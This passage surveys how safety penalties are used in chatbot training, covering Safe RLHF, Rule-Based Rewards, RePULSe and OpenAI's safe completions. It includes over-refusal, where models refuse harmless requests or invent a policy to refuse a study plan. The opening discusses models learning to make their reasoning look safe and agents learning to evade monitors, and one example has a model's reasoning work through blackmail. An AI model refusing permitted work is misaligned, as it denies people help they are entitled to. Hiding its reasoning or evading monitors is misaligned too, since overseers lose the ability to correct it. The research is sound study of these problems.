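Penalising only the final reply does not fully avoid the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) identifies two ways the reasoning can still come to look safe. A model that learns to write harmless-looking replies may carry the habit over to its reasoning. Harmless-looking reasoning also makes a harmless-looking reply more likely, so rewarding the reply reinforces both. Each policy gradient update changes the probability of the reasoning as well as the reply, even if the grader never reads the reasoning.

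In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If an agent gains 1 point by breaking a safety rule and loses 10 if a monitor catches it, it gains on average from breaking the rule whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in ten. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers that threshold to one in a hundred, but it also increases the reward for getting better at evading the monitor. Baum concludes that further training can make such an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive. This is an analysis of incentives, and how often real training follows it depends on how easily the model comes across ways to evade detection.

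A model has less to gain from hiding offensive text than from hiding the shortcuts in Google's result, because an insult does its harm when the user reads it, and the grader reads the same reply. Most users would be satisfied if a penalty taught a chatbot to keep insults out of its replies. The closest equivalent of a silent shortcut would be abuse that the grader fails to recognise, such as a coded term for an ethnic group or a condescending remark in polite language. Dangerous instructions are easier to disguise, because a chatbot can describe a procedure without using the words that a grader associates with weapons.

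## Adjustable penalties in Safe RLHF and Rule-Based Rewards

When a reward model learns only from comparisons, nobody sets the size of the penalty. The reward model for Anthropic's first assistant penalised a poison recipe no more than a curt answer if people rejected both equally often. Safe RLHF, from Peking University, and OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards measure harm separately from helpfulness, so the developer can choose how much each counts.

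### Separate scores for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had crowdworkers rank replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each reply safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category.

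Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives harmful replies higher numbers. For a pair in which A is the more harmful reply, its loss is

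L = −log σ(c(A) − c(B)) − log σ(s_A · c(A)) − log σ(s_B · c(B)),

where c is the cost and s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term depends only on the gap between the two costs, as in any reward model. The other two terms push the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe replies below it. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the reply is unsafe, and a cost of −3 to a 5% chance.

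A developer can use a cost model to set a limit on harm, but cannot do this with an ordinary reward model because its scores have no meaningful zero.

### A penalty that rises and falls

Safe RLHF maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. The chatbot's score for each reply is

(r(y) − λ · c(y)) / (1 + λ),

together with the usual charge for drifting from the reference model. The multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.25, the harmful answer scores higher (2.0 against 1.2). With λ at 1, the refusal does (1.5 against 0.5).

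The developer does not pick λ directly. Training adjusts it after each step by the rule

log λ(new) = log λ + η · λ · (average cost − limit),

where η controls the speed of adjustment. In the third round of training, Dai and colleagues started λ at 1, with η at 0.04 and a limit of −3. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so log λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08 and λ becomes 1.083. The cost's share of the total weight, λ/(1 + λ), grows from 50% to 52%. The increases get larger if nothing improves, and after seven such updates λ would be above 2. If instead the average cost drops to −5 after the first update, the second one brings λ back down to 0.993, and helpfulness counts for slightly more again.

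Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to stay within the limit, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. But if four replies in five have a cost of −5 and the fifth has a cost of +5, the average is exactly −3, and the multiplier stops rising even though a fifth of the replies are almost certainly unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods with stricter constraints. One requires high statistical confidence that the chatbot meets the limit, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

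### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful replies to about half of their test prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected new replies, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest chatbot and added the successful prompts to the training set. When asked for the ideal murder weapon in one attack, the first version declined to answer, then discussed which knives and guns would suit the purpose.

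The first round shifted replies towards lower harm scores, and the second further reduced the number of harmful replies. By the third, the chatbot was within its harm limit most of the time, so training mainly improved helpfulness. Over the three rounds, the harmful-response rate fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

| Change in Elo score from Alpaca-7B to the third version | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
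| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

A lead of 364 points means that people would find the new chatbot's reply more helpful about 89% of the time. This is striking because the first Anthropic assistants became less helpful as they became less harmful. But Alpaca was a weak chatbot with no preference training, so it had plenty of room to become both more helpful and less harmful. The test prompts also included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, and Dai and colleagues did not report whether the new chatbot refused harmless requests that look harmful.

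The multiplier, the new data and the attacks all contributed to these gains. To isolate the multiplier's effect, the researchers trained chatbots on r(y) − ν · c(y) with seven fixed values of ν and had GPT-4 compare their responses with Alpaca's. Values of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and values of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

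In principle, a fixed weight could do just as well as the adjustable multiplier, λ. If λ settles at some value, training with that value from the start has the same optimum. But the multiplier finds a suitable weight without a separate training run for each guess, and it can penalise unsafe text more heavily early in training than later. Trying seven fixed weights, with none between 2 and 5, is not enough to show that no fixed weight would match it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the adjustable one to models that also take images.

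The cost model matters at least as much as the rule for λ. When the researchers used the output of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved far less, presumably because a classifier gives little information about which of two unsafe replies is worse. Their own cost model labelled 95.6% of test replies correctly in the first round but only about 85% in later rounds. Harm that the cost model misses does not count towards the limit or raise the penalty.

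### Short statements about a reply

Safe RLHF gives the developer one number to set for all kinds of harm. OpenAI also wanted to control the details of a reply. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that when the instructions to human raters were vague, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. Fixing this would have meant collecting new labels.

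Rule-Based Rewards start from a written policy that sorts requests into three types. The chatbot should briefly refuse some requests, such as those for malware. It should respond more sympathetically to requests about self-harm, but without giving any method. It should comply with all other requests, including those that only mention harmful material, such as a request to classify a hateful message.

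For each reply, a grader, which is itself a language model, judges about 20 short statements. They include "contains a short apology", "expresses an inability to comply", "criticises the user's request" and "contains disallowed content". The grader answers yes or no, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ between 0 and 1. Combinations of statements also define five classes of reply, from ideal to disallowed, and their probabilities serve as further numbers. The total reward is

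R(y) = r(y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(y),

where r comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and each weight wᵢ can be positive or negative. The weights depend on the type of request, so a refusal can raise the reward for a bomb-making question and lower it for a question about baseball.

OpenAI fits the weights to examples whose correct order is known from the policy. For a request that calls for a refusal, a model writes one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the disallowed content. The fitting then minimises

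max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply)),

averaged over all pairs. This is zero only when the better reply leads by at least one point.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a bomb recipe at 2.0, a judgmental refusal at 0.7 and a polite refusal at 0.5. With weights of +1 for refusing, −1.5 for judging the user and −3 for disallowed content, the totals are −1.0, 0.2 and 1.5. Every gap is at least one point, so these weights need no change. If the weight for disallowed content were only −2, the recipe would score 0, only 0.2 below the judgmental refusal, and the fitting would make the penalty larger. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

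The method needs little human data, but it does need a capable grader. Researchers labelled 518 replies to check and improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

### Rules compared with human ratings

For comparison, OpenAI trained a reward model on 1-to-7 ratings from annotators who had worked with the same policy for months. The first chatbot trained this way refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. The safety ratings were enough to cause this even though they made up just 1% of the reward model's data.

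The researchers added badly rated refusals to the data and trained a second chatbot, which is the baseline in the table. The first two columns show blind ratings by members of the research team. The last column gives the results of an automatic check on unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Training | Safe replies | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to WildChat requests |
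| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The chatbot trained on human ratings refused 15% of harmless requests, including one asking how best to steal a base in baseball. The chatbot trained with Rule-Based Rewards refused 3%. Mu and colleagues also combine safety and willingness to answer into one score, weighting them equally. The chatbot trained with Rule-Based Rewards scored 97.1, and the one trained on human ratings scored 91.7.

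However, the human ratings produced the safer chatbot. The share of WildChat replies classified as unsafe was 4% to 5% with Rule-Based Rewards and 0.2% to 1.2% with human ratings, depending on which of three classifiers was used. A developer who considers one harmful reply much worse than one needless refusal could reasonably prefer the chatbot trained with human ratings.

That developer could also change the weights. In further tests with a smaller chatbot, the researchers set them by hand, from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied them all by ten. They also left out parts of the training. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings for the first two columns. The order here agrees with its text.)

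| Training of the smaller chatbot | Safe replies | Harmless requests answered | Ideal style in replies to harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on ideal replies, no reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| SFT on ideal replies, then rewards for helpfulness only | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0% |
| SFT on ideal replies, then Rule-Based Rewards | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards without the ideal replies | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
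| Rule-Based Rewards, weights set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rule-Based Rewards, the same weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

Multiplying the weights by ten made the chatbot nearly as safe as the one trained on human ratings. The share of requests it answered fell by 2.6 percentage points, but it still answered many more harmless requests than the chatbot trained on human ratings.

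Comparing the second and third rows helps test whether penalties are necessary. Both chatbots imitated the same ideal replies, but only one then received rewards that depended on safety. It gave about half as many unsafe replies (5.5% instead of 10.8%). Rule-Based Rewards also raise the score of good refusals, so penalties may not explain the whole improvement. The chatbot in the fourth row, trained without the ideal replies, was just as safe but refused more, which suggests that the ideal replies mainly prevented over-refusal.

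When the researchers added Rule-Based Rewards to the reward model trained on human ratings, the smaller chatbot answered 91.7% of harmless requests, up from 75.3%, but its share of safe replies fell from 99.3% to 96.2%.

Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where quality does not break down into simple statements. Even for safety, a statement such as "contains disallowed content" applies equally to a mild lapse and a catastrophic one. When OpenAI later trained GPT-5, it graded replies by the severity of the harm.

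### Different rewards for reasoning and answer

Developers of chatbots that reason before replying can also choose which part of the text to penalise. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that chatbots refuse too much partly because their reasoning only confirms a decision they have already made. Kim and Kumar therefore reward harmful reasoning and safe answers at the same time. They want the model to consider what a dangerous reading of the request would involve, and then decide whether the request warrants that reading.

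They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, an automatic tool scores the harmfulness of the model's reasoning and its answer separately, from 0 to 1. The reward for the reasoning is its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is one minus its harmfulness score. On harmless prompts, the reward measures helpfulness.

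Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole text. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. The training method, GRPO, makes this likely because it compares each text only with others in its group. Suppose every answer is perfectly safe and earns 1, while half of the texts earn 0.1 for their reasoning and half earn 0.3. GRPO's weights are then −1 and +1, as large as if half of the answers had been safe and half harmful, so the reasoning reward controls the training even though the researchers meant it to be minor.

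Leaving out texts with perfectly safe answers caused the opposite problem. The reasoning became less harmful, because in the remaining texts safe answers tended to follow safe reasoning. Training worked once the reasoning and the answer had separate rewards and were compared with the group separately. The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety under attack and willingness to answer, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for a reward on the answer alone.

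Those differences are modest, and the score is a quadratic mean, which is slightly higher when results are uneven. A model that scores 100% on one measure and 80% on the other gets 0.906, while a model with 90% on both gets 0.900. A more direct test replaces the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text and lets the model continue. On one set of harmful requests, its answers then scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its answers.

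The approach is the reverse of the training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, which in effect penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. The approach gives the model no incentive to hide harmful thoughts, but it produces harmful text. In one published example, the model works through how to blackmail someone with explicit images before it declines to help. A developer using this method would have to hide the reasoning from users.

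### When two penalties are about equal

A penalty for harmful replies and a penalty for needless refusals have opposite effects on how often a chatbot refuses, so their relative size matters. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, set both for SAFE-PRO, a method for training chatbots that take images as well as text. In their main example, a user shows a photo of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks the chatbot to follow the instructions on the labels. Mixing the two products releases chlorine gas, but using only one is fine. SAFE-PRO trains the chatbot to ask which the user intends.

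The reward is

R = 1.0 · (safe answer) + 0.2 · (helpfulness) − 0.3 · (needless refusal) + 0.05 · (few questions).

In early experiments, the researchers gave safety and over-refusal about the same weight, and the chatbot swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They mention this in one sentence and give no figures for the swings.

A short calculation suggests why it might happen. Suppose the chatbot can only answer or refuse, a request is harmful with probability q, and the two smaller terms are negligible. An answer is safe with probability 1 − q, so its average reward is 1 − q. A refusal is always safe, so its reward is 1, minus the over-refusal penalty if the request is harmless. With a penalty of 0.3, answering has the higher average reward only if q is below 23%. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. The training dialogues are ambiguous by design, and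 the simulated user's intent may be safe or unsafe, so q is probably close to 50% for many of them. A small change in the chatbot's estimate of q could then turn many refusals into answers, or many answers into refusals.

With the final weights, the chatbot refused 19.7% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 33.5% without the over-refusal penalty and 24.6% before any of this training. The penalty did not make the chatbot less safe, as 15.8% of test dialogues with an unsafe intent ended in an unsafe answer with the penalty and 18.0% without it. Being able to ask a question probably helps, because the chatbot can avoid a needless refusal without guessing what the user wants.

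### Bad replies too rare to penalise

In reinforcement learning, a penalty directly affects only the replies that the chatbot writes during training. Suppose a chatbot gives a terrible reply once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 100 points below the average. That lowers the average reward by 0.0001 points. A training run with 100,000 replies has about a 10% chance of including such a reply, but a service that handles a billion requests will produce about a thousand of them. Safe RLHF's multiplier would not adjust for it, because such a rare reply hardly changes the average cost.

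Training on other replies can still make the rare one less likely, but as training succeeds, bad replies turn up less often and the direct pressure on them fades. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose to search for such replies deliberately. Their method, RePULSe, aims to draw replies from the distribution

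q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−κ · r(y)),

which favours replies that have a low reward but that the chatbot might still plausibly write. This resembles the formula for the RLHF optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose the chatbot insults people once in a thousand replies, an insult has a reward of −3 and any other reply has a reward of 1. With κ at 2, insults make up 75% of q.

A second language model learns to write replies from this distribution while the chatbot trains. Zhao and colleagues chose a training objective that encourages it to cover many kinds of bad reply, where an ordinary attacker might settle on one that works. The chatbot's update is then

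Δθ ∝ E_p[(r(y) − b) · ∇ log p(y)] − α · E_q[∇ log p(y)],

where E_p is an average over the chatbot's own replies, E_q is an average over the low-reward replies, and α sets the strength of the extra penalty. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second is gradient ascent on whatever the search finds.

RePULSe's extra penalty should weaken as bad replies disappear, unlike gradient ascent on a fixed list of them, because q changes with the chatbot. If insults fall to one in a million, they make up only 0.3% of q in the example. The rest of q then looks like the chatbot's ordinary output, and the average of ∇ log p(y) over that output is zero, so the extra penalty nearly cancels out.

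The researchers first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a very small model, which had to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability that the model would use a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then barely lowered it further. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update, so the researchers gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. In larger experiments, they also report a better balance between average reward and bad outputs, and more resistance to adversarial prompts.

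A model that is unlikely to swear may still write badly. One that always continued with the same neutral word would score perfectly on this test, and Zhao and colleagues note that maximising a reward without constraint can cause this kind of collapse. In the small experiment, RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off than ordinary reinforcement learning when they added the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

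## Safe completions in GPT-5

Rule-Based Rewards graded each reply according to the type of request, so accurate grading depended on sorting requests correctly. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of training from whether the chatbot should refuse a request to whether its answer is safe. It calls this training safe completions. Safe completions builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

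### Recalling the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a summary of work by Melody Guan and colleagues, gives two reasons why earlier chatbots still complied with malicious requests and refused harmless ones. The chatbots had to answer at once, and had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples. Constitutional AI had written principles but used them only to produce training data, so the chatbot never learned the principles themselves.

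OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It takes safety-related prompts, adds the relevant part of its written policy to each, and has a model reason about the policy and answer. A judge model, which also sees the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and uses SFT to train the model on the reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to rules that the prompt no longer contains, the model has to learn to recall them.

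Next, during reinforcement learning, the judge scores new replies against the policy. Replies that violate it get low scores, which are the method's penalty. No person writes or labels any of the replies.

In one example, a user asks OpenAI's o1 model how to take payments for a porn site without the police being able to trace them. The user has scrambled the letters of the request and tells the model not to print the unscrambled version. o1 unscrambles the message in its reasoning, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

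In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. The table gives the share of prompts that each model handled correctly. XSTest consists of harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe replies to standard harmful requests | 99% | 100% |
| Safe replies to harder harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
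| Safe replies in toxic conversations from WildChat | 94.5% | 98% |
| Standard harmless requests answered | 91% | 93% |
| XSTest questions answered | 92.4% | 94% |

On the harder requests, unsafe replies fell from 28.7% to 8%, and over-refusal fell slightly. Over-refusal fell much more on prompts with images, where GPT-4o answered 48% of the harmless requests and o1 answered 96%, while safe replies to the harmful ones fell from 99% to 96%. These figures don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 also differed from GPT-4o in its general training to reason.

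A model that relies on its memory of a policy can also get the policy wrong. OpenAI ran a monitor over the reasoning behind about 100,000 replies, and it flagged 91 for making up a policy and withholding information because of it. In one case, a user asked for a study plan for an application to a Chinese university, and the model refused because it reasoned that writing one would be a kind of academic "doping".

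### One question in two wordings

OpenAI's announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building a bomb. OpenAI calls such questions dual-use because the user's intent is unclear and the answer has both harmless and harmful applications. They are especially common in biology and cybersecurity.

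*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3, which OpenAI had trained with deliberative alignment to either comply or refuse, responded to two versions of the same request. When a user asked in technical terms for the electrical specifications of a circuit to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, o3 supplied them in full, with a list of recommended components. When the request for the same specifications began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 classed it as being about explosives and refused in one sentence.

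Neither wording mentions hurting anyone. A bomb-maker whom o3 refused could rephrase the question, while a pyrotechnician who phrased it badly got no help.

When asked the technical version, GPT-5 declined to give the figures and explained why. It pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier or a circuit calculation with symbols in place of numbers. This response is safer than o3's full answer and more useful than o3's refusal. But it is worse for an honest pyrotechnician, who would have received the specifications from o3.

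### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

The SFT stage works as in deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests fully. When the policy restricts a subject without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. If it cannot safely fulfil any part of a request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out of a shop with earbuds in a bag. The model warns that this is illegal and recommends saving up for a pair.

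In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model gives the reply a safety score s and another gives it a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

A reply scores 1 for safety if it follows the policy perfectly, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and something in between if the violation is borderline or minor. It can score highly for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example with a clear explanation and a safe alternative. The reward models receive the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning, so they do not directly penalise dangerous thoughts.

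Suppose the chatbot writes four replies to the firework question, with the following invented scores. Their average reward is 0.3.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Reward minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Partial answer without dangerous detail | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
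| Complete instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

A reply that breaks the policy loses h(1 − s) of its helpfulness as a penalty. This is 0.4 for the answer with slightly too much detail and 1 for the complete instructions. With the average reward as the baseline, training makes both the complete instructions and the bare refusal less likely. Under the earlier training, the bare refusal would have earned full marks if the request counted as harmful.

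Under Rule-Based Rewards, the deduction for a harmful reply had to be large enough to outweigh its helpfulness score. Safe-completion training multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, so a reply with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is.

But a mild violation can still increase the reward. If extra detail raised the partial answer's helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowered its safety only to 0.8, the reward would rise to 0.72. Even the answer in the table with slightly too much detail scores above average, so training on that batch would make it more likely. The penalty also stops growing once a violation is definite, so instructions for stealing a car and instructions for spreading a disease can both score 0, the lowest possible score.

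The bare refusal has a reward only 0.1 higher than the complete instructions. At the optimum of the RLHF objective with β at 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of the refusal against the instructions by 2.7, while the odds of the partial answer against the instructions would grow about 1,100 times. The reward therefore discourages the dangerous answer mainly by favouring a good safe one. A model that never wrote a good safe answer would get little guidance from this reward, so the SFT stage is important.

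### A new line between safe and unsafe

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on crime. Under the old version, the model refused if the user seemed to be seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for an attack can all count. A user who asks for car thieves' most effective strategies may get a broad overview of well-known methods, but nothing more specific.

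The user's intent still matters. If someone writes "I want to blow up this building", the policy requires the model to politely refuse even general information that it could give another user. The safety score therefore depends partly on the request, and the partial answer in the table would not earn a safety score of 1 in this case.

### Results by apparent intent

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment. They trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, using refusal training for one and safe-completion training for the other and keeping everything else the same. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is closer to real use but less informative about the method, because GPT-5 also had a different architecture, different data and greater general ability.

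The prompts were roughly 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. Two thirds concerned illicit activity, and the rest concerned hate, sexual content or sensitive information. A language model judged the apparent intent of each prompt from its text alone. Each chatbot answered every prompt four times, and automatic graders marked each reply safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table compares the results of safe-completion training with those of refusal training.

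| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled experiment | Helpfulness, controlled experiment | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 against o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

(The safety differences are in percentage points, and the helpfulness differences are on the four-point scale.)

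The gain on dual-use requests in the controlled experiment is the best evidence for the method, because judging intent works worst on these requests. The gain in helpfulness on malicious requests doesn't mean that the model helped with crimes, since a model can gain more than a point by explaining its refusals and offering something else. A bare refusal scores 1 on the helpfulness scale, safety information scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3.

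The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe replies, which somewhat favours GPT-5. When o3 fully answered a dual-use question and the grader marked the answer unsafe, that answer didn't count towards o3's helpfulness, however useful it was to an honest user.

In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model's attempts to help led it to give slightly more unsafe replies than the refusal model to malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less harmful.

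#### How bad the failures were

A grader that did not see OpenAI's policy rated the harm in each unsafe reply as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both comparisons, unsafe replies from the models with safe-completion training were less severe. On malicious requests, these replies received fewer high ratings and more low ones. On harmless and dual-use requests, ratings shifted mainly from moderate to low or negligible.

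Yuan and colleagues also ran a test with 620 prompts related to biological weapons, including harmless ones that looked dangerous. In the controlled experiment, the two models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies, 14.7% were moderate or high in harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so its serious failures fell by more than these percentages suggest.

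#### Human reviewers

People outside OpenAI compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing the company's policy. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of replies.

| Comparison | Training | Replies judged safe | Comparisons in which its reply was more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled experiment | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
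| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers also graded the safety of replies on a four-level scale. Replies with the lowest grade, clearly unsafe, were a third less common with safe-completion training in the controlled experiment and half as common in GPT-5 as in o3. When asked which reply better balanced helping and avoiding harm, reviewers preferred the safe-completion models.

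The controlled experiment changed both the example replies and the reward at once. It did not include a model that stopped after SFT on the new kind of reply, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from better examples. Yuan and colleagues also did not test the same reward with a simple safe-or-unsafe score, which would have shown whether grading by severity made the remaining failures milder.

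### Safe completions in 2026

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, have since adopted the term. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still listed its main tests under "Disallowed Content" and measured the share of replies that did not violate the policy. The model's results were similar to those of earlier reasoning models, except on gore. By September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed such tests under "Safe Completions" and renamed the measure the safe completion rate. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, use the same heading.

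The renamed measure covers the model's actions as well as its words, which matters now that chatbots can use other software. But it only tests whether the response contains anything disallowed. A bare refusal passes, so a high safe completion rate does not show that a model gives the helpful partial answers that OpenAI designed the training to produce.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. It was also less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. OpenAI chose difficult test conversations from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. Astra also had new training against jailbreaks, and OpenAI does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of safe completions.

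OpenAI now gives more weight to who the user is. Astra follows stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Some tests use long conversations about self-harm or violence in which the danger isn't apparent from any single message. A safe answer to the firework question can therefore depend on the user and the rest of the conversation, as well as the wording of the prompt.

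The training doesn't guarantee that every version of a model behaves the same way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in one biosecurity test, with its external filters off, until OpenAI updated it.

### Objections to the rules and the graders

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the method works well for getting a model to follow a content policy, but he objects to relying on it for more than that. The model helps produce its own training data and judge its own outputs, with no human feedback in the loop, so training could entrench an early mistake instead of correcting it. He also fears that a model trained to avoid breaking written rules will not behave well where the rules are wrong or incomplete.

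Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI checks the results against human judgements after training, but he expects this to catch much the same problems as existing methods. The human reviews of safe completions also partly address the concern. Reviewers who had never seen the policy reached broadly the same conclusions as the automatic graders, so the improvement did not come only from satisfying a grader's peculiar reading of the rules. Human reviewers may be less reliable on technical subjects, since few people can tell which detail in an answer about virology would help someone make a weapon.

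A reader commenting on thezvi's post asks what a model should do when a rule forbids some outcome and an action has only a small chance of causing it. The safety score partly addresses this by giving borderline replies intermediate values. But someone still has to decide how much a small risk should lower the score, and OpenAI has not published a scale that would let outsiders judge those decisions.

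Long written policies may also be a poor way to teach models to behave safely. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* compares training on extensive safety codes with training on simple rules and worked cases. Referring to the detailed codes made models less helpful and did not consistently make them less harmful, while the cases led to safer behaviour in a wider range of situations. OpenAI's method may lose less helpfulness, because its reward measures helpfulness directly. The result still suggests that a model can follow a rule too literally, much as o1 did when it refused to write a study plan.

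Other researchers question how much a model should say once it has judged a request unsafe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. This avoids giving a partial answer to someone who should get none, but the boundary remains as sensitive to wording as before. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model on which the reasoning model was built.

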